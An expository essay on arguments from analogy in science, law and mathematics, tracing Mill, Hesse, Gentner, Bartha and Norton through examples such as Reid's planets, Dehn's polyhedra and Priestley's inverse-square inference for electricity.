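# Reasoning by analogy in science and policy: when it transfers evidence and when it misleads

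## How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy infers that one thing has a feature because a similar thing has it. A doctor argues this way when she expects a medicine to help a new patient because it helped earlier ones, as does a court that settles a new dispute the way earlier courts settled a similar one. In Aristotle's example, the Athenians would suffer by fighting their neighbours the Thebans because the Thebans had suffered by fighting their own neighbours, the Phocians.

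The conclusion of an argument from analogy goes beyond its premises, so it can be false even when the premises are true. Astronomy has examples of both true and false conclusions, some of which the philosopher John Norton collects in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Galileo saw shadows on the moon whose shape and motion resembled those of mountain shadows on earth, and he correctly inferred that the moon has mountains. He also found depressions there that resemble the beds of seas, but the moon has no seas. Later observers saw lines on Mars that looked like canals, but Mars has no canals.

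### The form of the argument

Set out step by step, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the argument runs:

1. S and T are alike in certain respects.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
3. So T has Q too, or a feature like it, Q*.

S is the *source*, the better-known case, and T is the *target*, the less-known case that the argument draws a conclusion about. The last clause of step 3 allows the inferred feature to differ between the two. For example, engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes. The same equations govern both systems, so a quantity measured in the pipes corresponds to a stress in the structure. A match in mathematical structure is called a *formal analogy*.

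Philosophers often explain the other terms with an argument about life on other planets. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), compared the earth with the five other planets known since antiquity. His argument fits into two columns:

| Earth (source) | Saturn, Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Mercury (target) |
|---|---|
| Revolves around the sun | All revolve around the sun, at other distances and in other periods |
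| Takes its light from the sun | All take their light from the sun |
| Turns on its axis, and so has day and night | Some are known to turn on an axis |
| Has a moon that gives light at night | Some have moons |
| Obeys the law of gravitation | All obey the same law |
| **Has living creatures** | **May have living creatures (inferred)** |

Modern retellings usually put only Mars in the right-hand column, so every row matches. Reid himself compared Earth with several planets, and two of his five similarities held for only some of them.

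The features that source and target are known to share, here the first five rows, make up the *positive analogy*. The features in which they are known to differ make up the *negative analogy*, or disanalogy. Both terms come from the economist and philosopher John Maynard Keynes, who wrote about analogy in 1921. The source may have something that the target lacks, or the reverse. Reid mentioned two differences, distance from the sun and length of the year, and gave them no weight. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source that the target is not yet known to have or lack. In 1785 it included life itself and most of what matters to a living thing on earth. To argue from analogy is to infer that the target has a particular feature from the neutral analogy.

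The philosopher Mary Hesse introduced two terms in 1966 that match the table's layout. A *horizontal relation* runs across a row and is a similarity or difference between a feature of the source and the matching feature of the target. A *vertical relation* runs down a column and connects features within one case, such as a cause and its effect. For example, the earth's rotation causes day and night, and sunlight sustains the plants that animals eat. Reid's case rests almost entirely on horizontal relations. He noted that a planet turning on its axis must have days and nights, but he did not explain how any feature on his list helps to produce life on earth.

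### What people use analogies for

People use analogies to find ideas as well as to support conclusions. After James Watson and Francis Crick published their model of DNA in 1953, the physicist George Gamow proposed to treat the relation between DNA and proteins as a problem in code-breaking. The bases of DNA formed an alphabet of four letters, and the amino acids from which cells build proteins formed an alphabet of twenty. Other scientists took up the idea and tested coding schemes on the computers of the day. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, call such an analogy generative because it yields a research strategy rather than a prediction about the target. They add that failed analogies of this kind leave few traces, since scientists usually drop an unfruitful strategy without writing it up. The published record therefore probably makes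 the method look more dependable than it is.

A speaker may also use an analogy to persuade. Hesse's example compares the state to a father and its citizens to his children. The speaker relies on what listeners already think children owe their fathers, and hopes they will conclude that citizens owe the state the same. The comparison gives them no new facts about states.

An argument from analogy may claim that a hypothesis is *probable*, meaning fairly likely to be true, or only that it is *plausible*, meaning that it deserves to be taken seriously and investigated. Plausibility is the weaker claim and, on one common understanding, does not come in degrees. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, similar in structure to morphine, as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect that researchers had previously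 seen only with morphine. He conjectured that the drug might share morphine's narcotic effects as well. He had no figure for how likely this was, but the analogy gave him enough reason to run the tests. Trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that meperidine was an effective painkiller.

Writers do not always distinguish the two claims. Charles Darwin wrote in an 1860 letter that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what was known of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then proposed to test whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts, which is how one treats a plausible idea. Some scholars argue that Darwin meant his analogy to provide more support than this. Reid cautiously found it "not unreasonable to think" that the planets had inhabitants, and saw some probability in the conclusion. Some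 seventy years later, the physicist David Brewster drew a far stronger conclusion on much the same grounds. He wrote in *More Worlds Than One* that once astronomers knew the form, size and motions of the earth and found the other planets to be alike, "analogy compelled us to believe" that they were inhabited.

Philosophers who want to measure support use the idea of *confirmation*. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H when learning E raises the probability of H:

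P(H | E) > P(H)

Here P(H) is the probability of H before anyone learns E, and P(H | E) is its probability given E. Evidence can confirm a hypothesis a good deal and still leave it improbable. If a discovery raised the chance of life on some planet from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, it would confirm the hypothesis that life exists there, but the hypothesis would still very likely be false. Unless H is already certain or ruled out, the inequality holds exactly when E is more probable if H is true than if H is false. In *Analogy and Confirmation Theory*, Hesse discussed the argument from analogy in these terms and argued that inductive arguments must contain elementary analogical inferences if they are to apply to the real world.

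### Why counting similarities fails

The obvious way to judge an argument from analogy is to count similarities and differences. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this idea in *A System of Logic* (1843). He held that every resemblance between two things, unless we know it to be irrelevant, makes it more probable that they share a further feature, and every difference makes it less probable. If long observation shows that B agrees with A in nine out of ten of its known properties, Mill thought, the odds are nine to one that B has any given further property that A derives from its others.

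Mill was wary of the results. He accepted that some planets closely resemble the earth, with atmospheres, clouds and signs of polar snow, and that their known features, on balance, suggested that they were inhabited. But he gave the argument very little weight because people knew so little of what there was to know about the planets.

A deeper difficulty is that there is no single correct way to count similarities. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve respects in which lightning agrees with the "electrical fluid" that he studied in the laboratory, and he predicted from them that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. The first item on his list is "giving light" and the second is the colour of the light. Someone else could reasonably count these as one similarity, or count three by dividing the light into brightness, duration and colour. Reid's table has the same problem. It has separate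 rows for revolving around the sun and obeying the law of gravitation, but the planets revolve around the sun because they obey that law, so it is far from clear that the two rows should count as two similarities. A rule that makes support depend on the number of similarities therefore gives different results for different ways of drawing up the list, and it provides no way to choose between them.

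The person who lists the similarities usually wants the conclusion to be true. Reid's five similarities include nothing about air, water or temperature, and a sceptic could have used the same astronomy to list more differences. The selection need not be dishonest, since Reid himself warned that people naturally suppose things to be more alike than they are. He pointed out that ancient anatomists seldom dissected human bodies and worked instead on the four-footed animals they thought closest to us in structure. Modern anatomists found many mistakes that resulted from this.

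The counting rule would fail even with a complete and honest list of similarities, because many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. *Models, Analogies, and Theories* (Peter Achinstein, 1964) argues against the view that two theories are analogous whenever they have the same logical structure. Its counterexample compares the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" (equal in length) among line segments. Both relations are reflexive (everything bears the relation to itself), symmetric (if A bears it to B, B bears it to A) and transitive (if A bears it to B and B bears it to C, A bears it to C), so the formal analogy is exact. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that line segments of equal length probably do so too. Under the counting rule, the three shared properties would still give that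 conclusion some support.

The definition of confirmation shows where the rule goes wrong. All of the sun's planets revolve around it, so that feature is equally probable whether or not a planet has inhabitants, and it cannot raise the probability that a planet is inhabited. To find out whether having a moon should count, Reid would have needed to know whether inhabited planets are more likely to have moons than uninhabited ones, but in 1785 the earth was the only planet known to be inhabited.

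Mill's version avoids part of this problem because it excludes features we know to be irrelevant, so the swans are not a counterexample to it. But once we have judged which features are relevant, counting them adds little, and Mill's discussion of the moon shows that such a judgment can overturn the count. The moon resembles the earth in being solid, opaque and nearly spherical, in turning on its axis and in receiving about the same heat and light from the sun. It differs in being smaller and more uneven, and in having no detectable air and, so far as anyone could tell, no water. By number alone, the resemblances and differences might balance. But animals on earth cannot live without air and water, so any inhabitants of the moon must be sustained by something quite different. Mill concluded that the remaining resemblances are therefore reasons against life on the moon, because the more the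 moon is like the earth in other ways, the less likely it is to support life in a different way.

Logic textbooks keep the counting rule but qualify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight common guidelines. An analogy is stronger the more similarities there are and weaker the more differences. Ignorance about either case weakens it. A modest conclusion is easier to support than a bold one. Causal relations count for more than other relations, and structural similarities count for more than superficial ones. Several analogies that support the same conclusion are better than one. The similarities and differences must be relevant to the conclusion.

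These guidelines can conflict. In 1933 the philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument suggestive because its conclusion was so modest, while Mill had dismissed it because of how little anyone knew. Each was applying a guideline from the list, which does not rank them. Most of the guidelines also concern an argument's strength, so they offer little help to someone in Schaumann's position, who wants to know only whether an idea is worth testing. The guideline about relevance governs the others, since no one can apply the first two without it, but it is the one textbooks leave unexplained.

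A single relevant difference can defeat any number of similarities, as courts found when they asked how far a manufacturer's duty of care extends. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords held that the maker of a bottle of ginger beer owed a duty of care to a woman who said she had fallen ill because the bottle contained a dead snail. The maker could foresee that carelessness would harm the consumer, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents before drinking them. A later court applied the principle by analogy to an engineering firm whose careless repair had caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects. A crane is more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is in most ways, but the courts looked at whether the injured person could have inspected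 the thing that hurt them.

The judges knew which feature to look for because the principle they were applying specified it. A scientist or a minister who reasons from one case to another seldom has such a principle and has to work out what makes a similarity relevant. Hesse, Norton, the psychologist Dedre Gentner and the philosopher Paul Bartha have each tried to answer that question.

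## Tests proposed for telling good analogies from bad ones

### Hesse's three conditions

Hesse gave her answer in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), which deals almost entirely with the natural sciences. As Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, sets it out, an acceptable argument from analogy must meet three conditions:

1. The source and target share some observable features. Hesse meant likenesses that people notice before they have a theory of either case, such as the likeness between an echo and a reflection.
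2. The vertical relations, which connect the features within each case, are causal "in some acceptable scientific sense".
3. No essential property or causal relation of the source belongs to the negative analogy.

Hesse's simplest example is an argument that there might be people on the moon. The earth and the moon are both spheres, so the argument meets the first condition, but it fails the third because people need air and the moon has none. A difference like this, in something that helps to produce the inferred feature, is a *critical difference*. The shared shape doesn't support the argument, because being round does not help to produce people. An argument that fails Hesse's conditions gives its conclusion no support, however many similarities there are. Her conditions also rule out Achinstein's swan example, because the logical properties of "has the same colour as" do not cause swans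 to flock.

Each condition also rules out some good arguments. The first excludes all analogical arguments in mathematics, as well as cases in physics where the only known match was between two sets of equations. It is hard to apply even to one of Hesse's own examples, the likeness between the pitch of a sound and the colour of light. Norton points out in *The Material Theory of Induction* that using this likeness requires numerical measures of pitch and colour, and that both measures depend on a wave theory.

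Franklin's lightning rod is the standard counterexample to the second condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no one knew of a causal link between the twelve properties on his list and the electrical fluid's attraction to points. Franklin knew only that they occurred together in the laboratory, and he ended his argument with "Let the experiment be made." The argument was still a good reason to put up a rod, and in 1752 experimenters in France put one up and drew sparks from it during a thunderstorm.

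A defender of Hesse could reply that regularly occurring together is a kind of causal relation. Hesse discussed several accounts of causation, including one on which causes are things that regularly occur with their effects and another on which a cause must produce its effect. Franklin's argument meets her condition under the first account but not the second, and Hesse did not choose between them. Choosing the first would have made her condition very easy to meet.

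Which properties count as "essential" in the third condition should depend on the inference being drawn. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work, so heat is not conserved as a fluid is. Hesse held that this discovery made the analogy unacceptable, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids. The analogy does wrongly imply that a steam engine gives out all the heat it takes in, as a water wheel passes on all its water. But it is still reliable for calculating how heat spreads along an iron bar, because almost none of the heat turns into work there. Hesse should therefore have judged each argument that uses the analogy, rather than the analogy as a whole.

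### Gentner's systems of linked relations

In Gentner's 1983 *structure-mapping* theory, the strength of an analogy depends on how the features of each case fit together. An attribute describes a single thing, as in "the sun is yellow." A relation connects two or more things, as in "the sun attracts a planet." A higher-order relation connects other relations, as in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve."

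Under Gentner's *systematicity principle*, people are more likely to carry over a feature that belongs to a connected system than an isolated one. Suppose a student compares the solar system with an atom, pairing the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. She drops the sun's colour because nothing else in the comparison depends on it. She keeps the sun's attraction of the planets, their revolving around it and the causal link between the two, because these form a connected system. If she knows that the nucleus attracts the electrons but not how they move, she infers that they revolve. Gentner and her colleagues built the principle into a computer program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, which searches for the mapping that matches as much connected structure as possible.

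The principle can also serve as a test: the more systematic the mapping behind an inference, the more plausible the inference. The test explains why unrelated similarities add little support to an argument, however many there are, and it does not need a definition of cause. But in the original theory, a mapping's score depends only on the form of the two descriptions, so a high score does not guarantee that the inference is true. The mapping between the solar system and the atom is highly systematic, yet physicists abandoned the idea that electrons travel in planetary orbits when quantum mechanics arrived.

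A more direct counterexample comes from the search for life on Mars. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is very cold now and was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so Antarctica matches present-day Mars more systematically than it matches ancient Mars. The systematicity principle therefore implies that the microbes are stronger evidence for life on Mars today than for life there long ago. But cold hinders life, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it, so the warmer ancient planet was the more promising place. The principle fails here because it gives a cause that prevents an effect the same weight as a cause that promotes it.

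Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes systematicity as a preference people show when they compare things, and she separates drawing an inference from evaluating it. The inference should fit the matched structure, should not contradict what we already know about the target, and should be relevant to the reasoner's goal, if there is one. These checks can remove a plainly false inference, but they would not correct the ranking of the two Mars arguments, since life on Mars today contradicts nothing we know. Other psychologists hold that people reason about causal analogies by a different process from the one they use for perceptual or mathematical ones, while Gentner's side replies that all of these show the same pattern of inference. That dispute is about how people think, so settling it would not by itself show that systematicity is a good measure of an argument's strength.

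### Determination rules

Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, looked for the background knowledge that would make an analogical inference certain, because they wanted a computer to draw conclusions by analogy only when they were justified. In their example, Bob and John each own a 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchback. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's very probably is too, but if John's car is red, nothing follows about the colour of Bob's. The two cars are equally similar in both arguments, so no measure of overall similarity can explain why only the first argument is good.

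The explanation is that a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its value but not its colour. A premise of this kind is a *determination rule*. In the simplest case it states that either everything with property P has property Q or nothing with P has Q:

(for all x, if P(x) then Q(x)) or (for all x, if P(x) then not Q(x))

A more general form covers quantities such as price. If any two things that agree in F also agree in G, then F determines G:

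for all x and y, if F(x) = F(y) then G(x) = G(y)

The two cars agree on all six factors, so under this rule the value of Bob's car follows deductively from the value of John's. Davies and Russell also required the source to contribute something to the conclusion. A premise that every such Mustang is worth $3,500 would make the argument valid, but then nobody would need to look at John's car. A determination rule avoids this problem, because someone can know which factors fix the price without knowing the price.

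However, people seldom have such a rule. Schaumann did not know every feature of a compound that affects whether it relieves pain. Researchers test drugs on animals partly to catch reactions that no theory predicts, so they cannot start with a complete list of what matters. Even some of Davies and Russell's rules are loose. They write that nationality determines native language "with a few exceptions", and a rule with exceptions no longer makes the inference certain. A related paper, *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988), defines a statistical counterpart of determination, but the user still has to know that it holds. Finding and defending the rule is usually at least as hard as defending the analogy. The approach is still useful in an argument, because a critic can ask which factors the other side thinks determine the outcome, and whether the two cases agree on all of them.

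### Bartha's articulation model

Most people who argue from analogy, like Schaumann, know some of the relevant factors but not others. Bartha designed his *articulation model*, published in 2010, for such arguments. It first requires *prior association*, a clearly stated connection in the source between the inferred feature and some of the source's other features. It also requires *potential for generalisation*, which means that we have no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

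Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, turns these requirements into a test. The first step is to state the connection in the source. It need not be causal in Hesse's sense, since it may also be a mathematical proof, an explanation, a function or a statistical correlation. The second step is to pick out the *critical factors*, X₁ to Xₙ, which play an essential part in the connection. The third is to identify their counterparts in the target, X₁* to Xₙ*. The argument then passes if it meets two conditions:

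- Overlap: we know that at least one of the counterparts holds in the target.
- No critical difference: we do not know of any counterpart that fails to hold in the target.

If the argument passes, its conclusion Q* is plausible. The argument that there are people on the moon fails because the moon has no air. The argument about the colour of Bob's car fails at the first step, since nothing connects being a Mustang with being red. Franklin's argument passes, because a correlation counts as a connection and he knew of no critical difference.

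Geometry provides a clearer example because the connection in the source case is a proof. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might conjecture that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but only the differences that affect the proof matter.

One proof uses the inequality of means. The ordinary average of several positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean (the square root of the product for two numbers, the cube root for three), and the two are equal only when all the numbers are equal. A rectangle with sides a and b has perimeter P = 2(a + b) and area A = ab, so

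√(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 = P/4, and therefore A ≤ (P/4)²

with equality only when a = b, which makes the rectangle a square. The proof depends on a few things, and each has a counterpart for boxes:

| Rectangle (source) | Box (target) |
|---|---|
| Sides a and b | Edges a, b and c |
| Perimeter P = 2(a + b) | Surface S = 2(ab + bc + ca) |
| Area A = ab | Volume V = abc |
| Inequality of means for two numbers | Inequality of means for three numbers |
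| **The square has the largest area** | **The cube has the largest volume (inferred)** |

None of these counterparts fails, so the conjecture is plausible. To prove it, we apply the inequality to the areas of the three different faces, ab, bc and ca. Their product is a²b²c², which is V², and their sum is half the surface, so

V² = (ab)(bc)(ca) ≤ ((ab + bc + ca)/3)³ = (S/6)³

with equality only when ab = bc = ca, and so a = b = c. With a surface of 24, for instance, a cube with edges of 2 has a volume of 8, while a box measuring 1 by 2 by 3⅓ has a volume of only 6⅔.

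The result of the test can depend on how one sets up the source. Bartha works the example with calculus and treats the perimeter of the box, rather than its surface, as the counterpart of a rectangle's perimeter. The resulting conjecture is also true. Bar-Natan's *Odds, Ends, Unfinished* describes a proof by picture, in which four rectangles measuring a by b fit inside a square of side a + b, so 4ab cannot exceed (a + b)². In three dimensions the same idea would require packing twenty-seven boxes into a cube of side a + b + c, which is much harder. Someone who knew only the picture would have had less reason for confidence in the conjecture than someone who knew the inequality.

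A plausible conjecture can still be false, as a different problem in geometry shows. Straight cuts and rearrangement can turn any polygon into any other polygon of the same area. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a 16-by-9-inch brownie. One cut divides it into a 9-by-12 piece and a 9-by-4 piece, and further cuts divide the smaller piece into three 3-by-4 pieces. These fit in a row along the 12-inch side of the larger piece to complete a 12-by-12 square. The general proof cuts a polygon into triangles, turns each triangle into a rectangle, turns each rectangle into one of a fixed width, and stacks the results. Polygons of equal area produce the same stack, so any one of them can be turned into any other.

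By analogy, one might conjecture that straight cuts will turn any polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) into any other of the same volume. One can cut every polyhedron into tetrahedra, which are pyramids with triangular bases, and one can turn boxes into other boxes of equal volume. Before 1900, nobody knew whether one could always turn a tetrahedron into a box, so this step belonged to the neutral analogy and the conjecture passed Bartha's test. Max Dehn showed that the conjecture is false soon after David Hilbert included the question in his 1900 list of open problems.

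Dehn's argument, in its modern form, uses a quantity that cutting and reassembling cannot change. It starts with a function f of angles that is additive, so that f(α + β) = f(α) + f(β), and for which f(180°) = 0. The quantity is the sum, over all edges of a polyhedron, of the edge's length times f of the angle between the two faces that meet there. A cut across an edge divides its length, and a cut along an edge divides its angle, so neither changes the total. A cut also creates new edges, but the angles around these add up to 180° or 360°, so they contribute nothing. All the angles of a cube are 90°, and f(90°) is zero because 2f(90°) = f(180°) = 0, so the total for a cube is zero. The faces of a regular tetrahedron meet at about 70.5°. This angle is not a rational multiple of 180°, so we can choose an f that equals 1 there, which makes the total greater than zero. A regular tetrahedron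 therefore cannot be cut up and reassembled into a cube. Nobody could have listed this critical difference between the two solids before Dehn found it.

Requiring only one shared critical factor may seem too lenient. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's 2010 book of the same title, Easwaran shared this worry until he reached Bartha's defence, which starts with a used-car buyer. She knows that one car is a red 2006 Toyota Prius, and she has not ruled it out. She knows only that another is a red Toyota. For all she knows, the second car matches the first in every way she cares about, so it would be unreasonable to rule it out while still considering the first. She could reasonably rule out the first while still considering the second, however, because she may have something against the 2006 Prius in particular.

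Bartha applies the same reasoning to hypotheses. If we had known only as much about the source as we now know about the target, it would have been a mistake to dismiss Q, because Q turned out to be true. So we should not dismiss Q* in the target either. This argument shows that Q* might be true and deserves a look, but not that it deserves one before all the other ideas we have no reason to dismiss. To rank plausible conclusions, Bartha compares the strength of the connection in the source, the extent of the positive analogy and the number of separate analogies that support the same conclusion.

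The model is most helpful when research keeps changing the list of critical factors. On earth, life needs an atmosphere and liquid water, so the argument for life on Mars weakened when astronomers found that Mars lacked them. It grew stronger again when they found that Mars had both billions of years ago. The Antarctic microbes showed that cold is not a critical difference. Reid's moons had no known connection with life in 1785, but they may matter, because some scientists conjecture that life on earth began in tide pools. Easwaran points out that the moons of Mars are too small to raise tides. If the conjecture is right, the two planets differ critically in their moons, which Reid counted as a similarity.

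Easwaran also complains that Bartha leaves part of the evaluation to "good judgment", which seems to him close to giving up on having a model. Nappo (2021), in *Close encounters with scientific analogies of the third kind*, objects that Hesse's and Bartha's classifications both overlook non-causal analogies, and he gives examples from physics, biology and economics.

### Norton's local facts

Norton thinks that adding more conditions will never solve the problem. Deductive logic has some rules without exceptions, such as the rule that one may infer q from "if p then q" and p. The proposed rules for analogy either have exceptions or avoid them by being vague. Requiring a causal connection, the usual remedy, does not prevent mistakes. Living under water is causally connected with having gills, but whales live under water and have none. Norton objects to Bartha's model in particular because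 it relies on other forms of reasoning, such as prediction and explanation, to connect the features of the source. A complete set of formal rules for analogy would therefore need rules for those as well.

In Norton's own theory, what makes an argument from analogy good is a fact about the two cases, which he calls the *fact of analogy*. It differs from one argument to the next and has no general form. Galileo's argument for mountains on the moon illustrates how it works. Galileo watched the boundary between the bright and dark parts of the moon as sunlight advanced. Points of light appeared in the dark part, grew, and joined the bright part, as mountain peaks on earth catch the sun while the plains below are still in shadow. The fact of analogy is that the changing patches on the moon are shadows formed by straight rays of sunlight. Given that fact, the rest is geometry. The ray that lights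 a peak grazes the moon at the boundary, so the ray, the moon's radius r and the line from the moon's centre to the peak form a right-angled triangle. If d is the distance from the boundary to the peak and h is the peak's height, then

h = √(r² + d²) − r

Some peaks lit up at one twentieth of the moon's diameter from the boundary between light and dark. Galileo took the diameter to be 2,000 miles, so the radius is 1,000 miles, the peaks were 100 miles from the boundary, and their height comes to just under five miles. He claimed only that they were more than four miles high.

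This argument depends very little on the earth. Norton remarks that Galileo could have used a person's head turning towards a lantern, with the tip of the nose lighting up first. It is uncertain whether the patches are shadows. Galileo suggested that a layer of dense material might surround the moon, and he had to assume that it did not bend the light enough to make peaks appear.

Norton finds scientists treating analogies the same way elsewhere. Engineers who study hot gas flowing through a tube use the *Reynolds analogy* between the gas's loss of momentum through friction with the walls and its loss of heat to them. In its exact form the analogy is an equation, f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. Friction is easy to work out from the drop in pressure, but heat transfer is much harder to measure, so engineers would like to infer heat transfer from friction.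 To find out when they can, they take measurements instead of weighing similarities against differences. The equation fails for smoothly flowing fluids and for turbulent liquids, and it holds only roughly for turbulent gases.

Bartha agrees that the theory works for Galileo and for the Reynolds analogy, where people can identify the fact and support it independently. He objects that in many other arguments the fact of analogy is itself in doubt. A general theorem covers squares, cubes and their counterparts in higher dimensions, but a mathematician who guesses the result for cubes does not reason from that theorem, and may discover it later by following up the guess. In 1871 the physicist George Stoney suggested that the separate lines in the spectrum of hydrogen arise from vibrations like the harmonics of a violin string. He had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate this way, because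 that was what his analogy was meant to suggest.

Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, agrees that scientists often do not know the fact of analogy when they begin, and that an account like Bartha's could help them in practice. But he writes that he is concerned with what justifies an inference, and a fact can do that even if nobody has identified it, just as physicists rely on mathematical axioms that many of them could not name. If there is no such fact, the inference is a fallacy, as Stoney's was, because spectral lines have a quantum-mechanical origin and do not come from anything like a vibrating string.

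Under Norton's standard, therefore, the inference from squares to cubes was always justified and the inference from polygons to polyhedra never was, while Bartha's standard treats the two alike. But nobody could have told them apart in Norton's way before 1900. Stoney could not have used Norton's standard to decide whether his idea deserved a test, because he would have needed to know how the lines arise. He could have used Bartha's test, and his idea passed it given what physicists knew in 1871.

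## Gravity as a guide to electricity, and sound as a guide to light

Stoney's idea was wrong even though it passed Bartha's test. An older argument about the force between electric charges, published by the chemist Joseph Priestley in 1767, also passes the test and was right.

### Priestley's argument

Franklin had noticed that cork balls hanging inside a charged cup moved towards neither side. According to *Electricity in Warrington*, on the history website Revolutionary Players, Priestley followed this up on 21 December 1766 and found that he could draw electricity from the outside of a charged metal cup but none from the inside. Isaac Newton had proved that a uniform spherical shell of matter exerts no gravity on anything inside it, because gravity falls with the square of the distance. In *The history and present state of electricity, with original experiments*, Priestley asked whether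 one might infer that electrical attraction is "subject to the same laws with that of gravitation", which would mean that it also falls with the square of the distance.

Newton's result follows from geometry. Take any point inside the shell and draw two narrow cones from it in exactly opposite directions. One cuts a small patch out of the near side of the shell, at distance r₁, and the other cuts a patch out of the far side, at distance r₂. A straight line through a sphere meets the surface at the same angle at both ends, so the patches have the same shape and their areas are αr₁² and αr₂², where α is the same for both. Let the shell have mass σ per unit of area, and let the force fall as the distance to the power k. The two patches pull in opposite directions, so the net pull is proportional to

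σαr₁²/r₁ᵏ − σαr₂²/r₂ᵏ

When k = 2, each term equals σα and they cancel. The same holds for every pair of cones, and together the cones cover the whole shell, so there is no force at any point inside.

No other exponent gives this result. Suppose a point inside a shell of radius two metres is one metre from the nearest patch of wall and three metres from the patch directly opposite. The far patch has nine times the area of the near one. If force fell in inverse proportion to distance, the far patch would pull 9/3 = 3 times as hard as the near one, and objects would drift towards the centre. If force fell with the cube of the distance, the far patch would pull only 9/27 = 1/3 as hard, and objects would drift towards the wall.

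The philosopher Doreen Fraser (2022), in *Justifying the use of purely formal analogies in physics*, follows Bartha in setting out Priestley's argument like this:

| Gravity (source) | Static electricity (target) |
|---|---|
| Uniform spherical shell of matter | Uniformly charged spherical shell |
| No gravitational force inside | No electric force inside |
| An inverse-square law would explain this | An inverse-square law would explain this |
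| **Gravity obeys an inverse-square law** | **Electric force obeys an inverse-square law (inferred)** |

Charge differs from mass in ways that might have spoiled the argument. Matter only attracts, while in the theory of Franz Aepinus, which the Encyclopaedia Britannica set out in 1797, the particles of the electric fluid repel each other. This difference is harmless, since reversing the direction of every force leaves a balance undisturbed. *No actual measurement ... was required*, by the historian Isobel Falconer (2016), recounts other objections from writers in the 1780s, among them Tiberio Cavallo and Martinus van Marum. One was that Priestley's cup was open at the top, whereas Newton's theorem is about a closed sphere. Another was that charge can move about on a metal surface, while the matter in a shell stays where it is.

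On a closed metal sphere, charges spread out evenly, so the sphere matches Newton's uniform shell. But Priestley used a cup, and a cup's mass exerts a small gravitational pull on objects inside it. He found no electricity inside the cup because the charges had moved to the outside, while its mass stayed in place. His evidence therefore depended partly on this difference between charge and mass, although his conclusion was correct.

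### Tests of the inverse-square law

Cavendish, an English physicist, tested the idea in 1772 and 1773. He placed a metal globe inside a hollow metal sphere made of two hinged halves, joined the globe to the sphere with a wire, and charged them. If the exponent were not exactly 2, a force would push charge along the wire, towards or away from the centre, and leave the globe charged. Cavendish removed the wire, opened the sphere and tested the globe with a pair of pith balls, which would spread apart if it were charged. He found no charge. From the smallest charge he could have detected, he calculated that the exponent could not differ from 2 by more than about 1/50. He never published the experiment, and it remained unknown for almost a century.

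The credit went to Charles-Augustin Coulomb, who in 1785 measured the force directly with a torsion balance, in which the force between two charged balls twists a fine wire. He published only three data points. Falconer reports that two historians have since rebuilt the experiment. Peter Heering judged that it could have shown little more than that the exponent lies between one and three, while Alberto Martínez got results closer to two.

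In the 1830s the electrician William Snow Harris measured the force between strongly charged bodies and concluded that it fundamentally falls in simple proportion to distance. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, replied that the charges had shifted on Harris's conductors. He used the inverse-square law to calculate how the total force between such conductors should vary, and argued that Harris's readings agreed with the results within the accuracy Harris could achieve. The movement of charge, which had helped Priestley, was a source of error for anyone who tried to measure the force.

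In 1877 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell and his student Donald MacAlister therefore repeated Cavendish's experiment with a sphere that stayed closed throughout and a far more sensitive instrument. They found that the exponent could not differ from 2 by more than 1/21,600.

The reasoning behind these experiments has a gap, because an inverse-square law implies that the globe has no charge, but other laws might imply this too. To rule out other laws, Cavendish considered exponents between one and two and between two and three. He assumed that the force varied as some power of the distance, which his biographers Christa Jungnickel and Russell McCormmach attribute to the example of gravity. The philosopher Jon Dorling points out that many of Cavendish's contemporaries had no reason to accept this assumption. Some thought that an atmosphere of electric fluid surrounded each charged body, and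 such a theory need not involve any simple law of distance. So the analogy suggested Cavendish's hypothesis and also supplied the short list of alternatives that his experiment eliminated.

Maxwell tried to show that no alternative of any kind would work. Suppose the electric potential at a distance r from a unit of charge is f(r)/r. The force is the rate at which the potential changes with distance, and for an inverse-square law f is constant. At a distance p from the centre of a charged sphere of radius a, the potential is proportional to

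f(a + p) + f(a − p)

If there is no force inside, this sum is the same for every p, so the rate of change of f must satisfy

f′(a + p) = f′(a − p)

Maxwell concluded that f′ is a constant, which gives the inverse-square law. But an experiment with one sphere has only one radius a, and the equation then requires only that f′ be symmetrical about a. The function f′(r) = (r − a)² also satisfies the equation, and it gives a different law of force. Excluding every such function would require spheres of all sizes.

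Falconer considers this gap less serious than Dorling does, because earlier experimenters had found no electricity inside conductors of many sizes and shapes. This seems right, since the odd law in the example is tailored to one radius and would produce a force inside any sphere of a different size.

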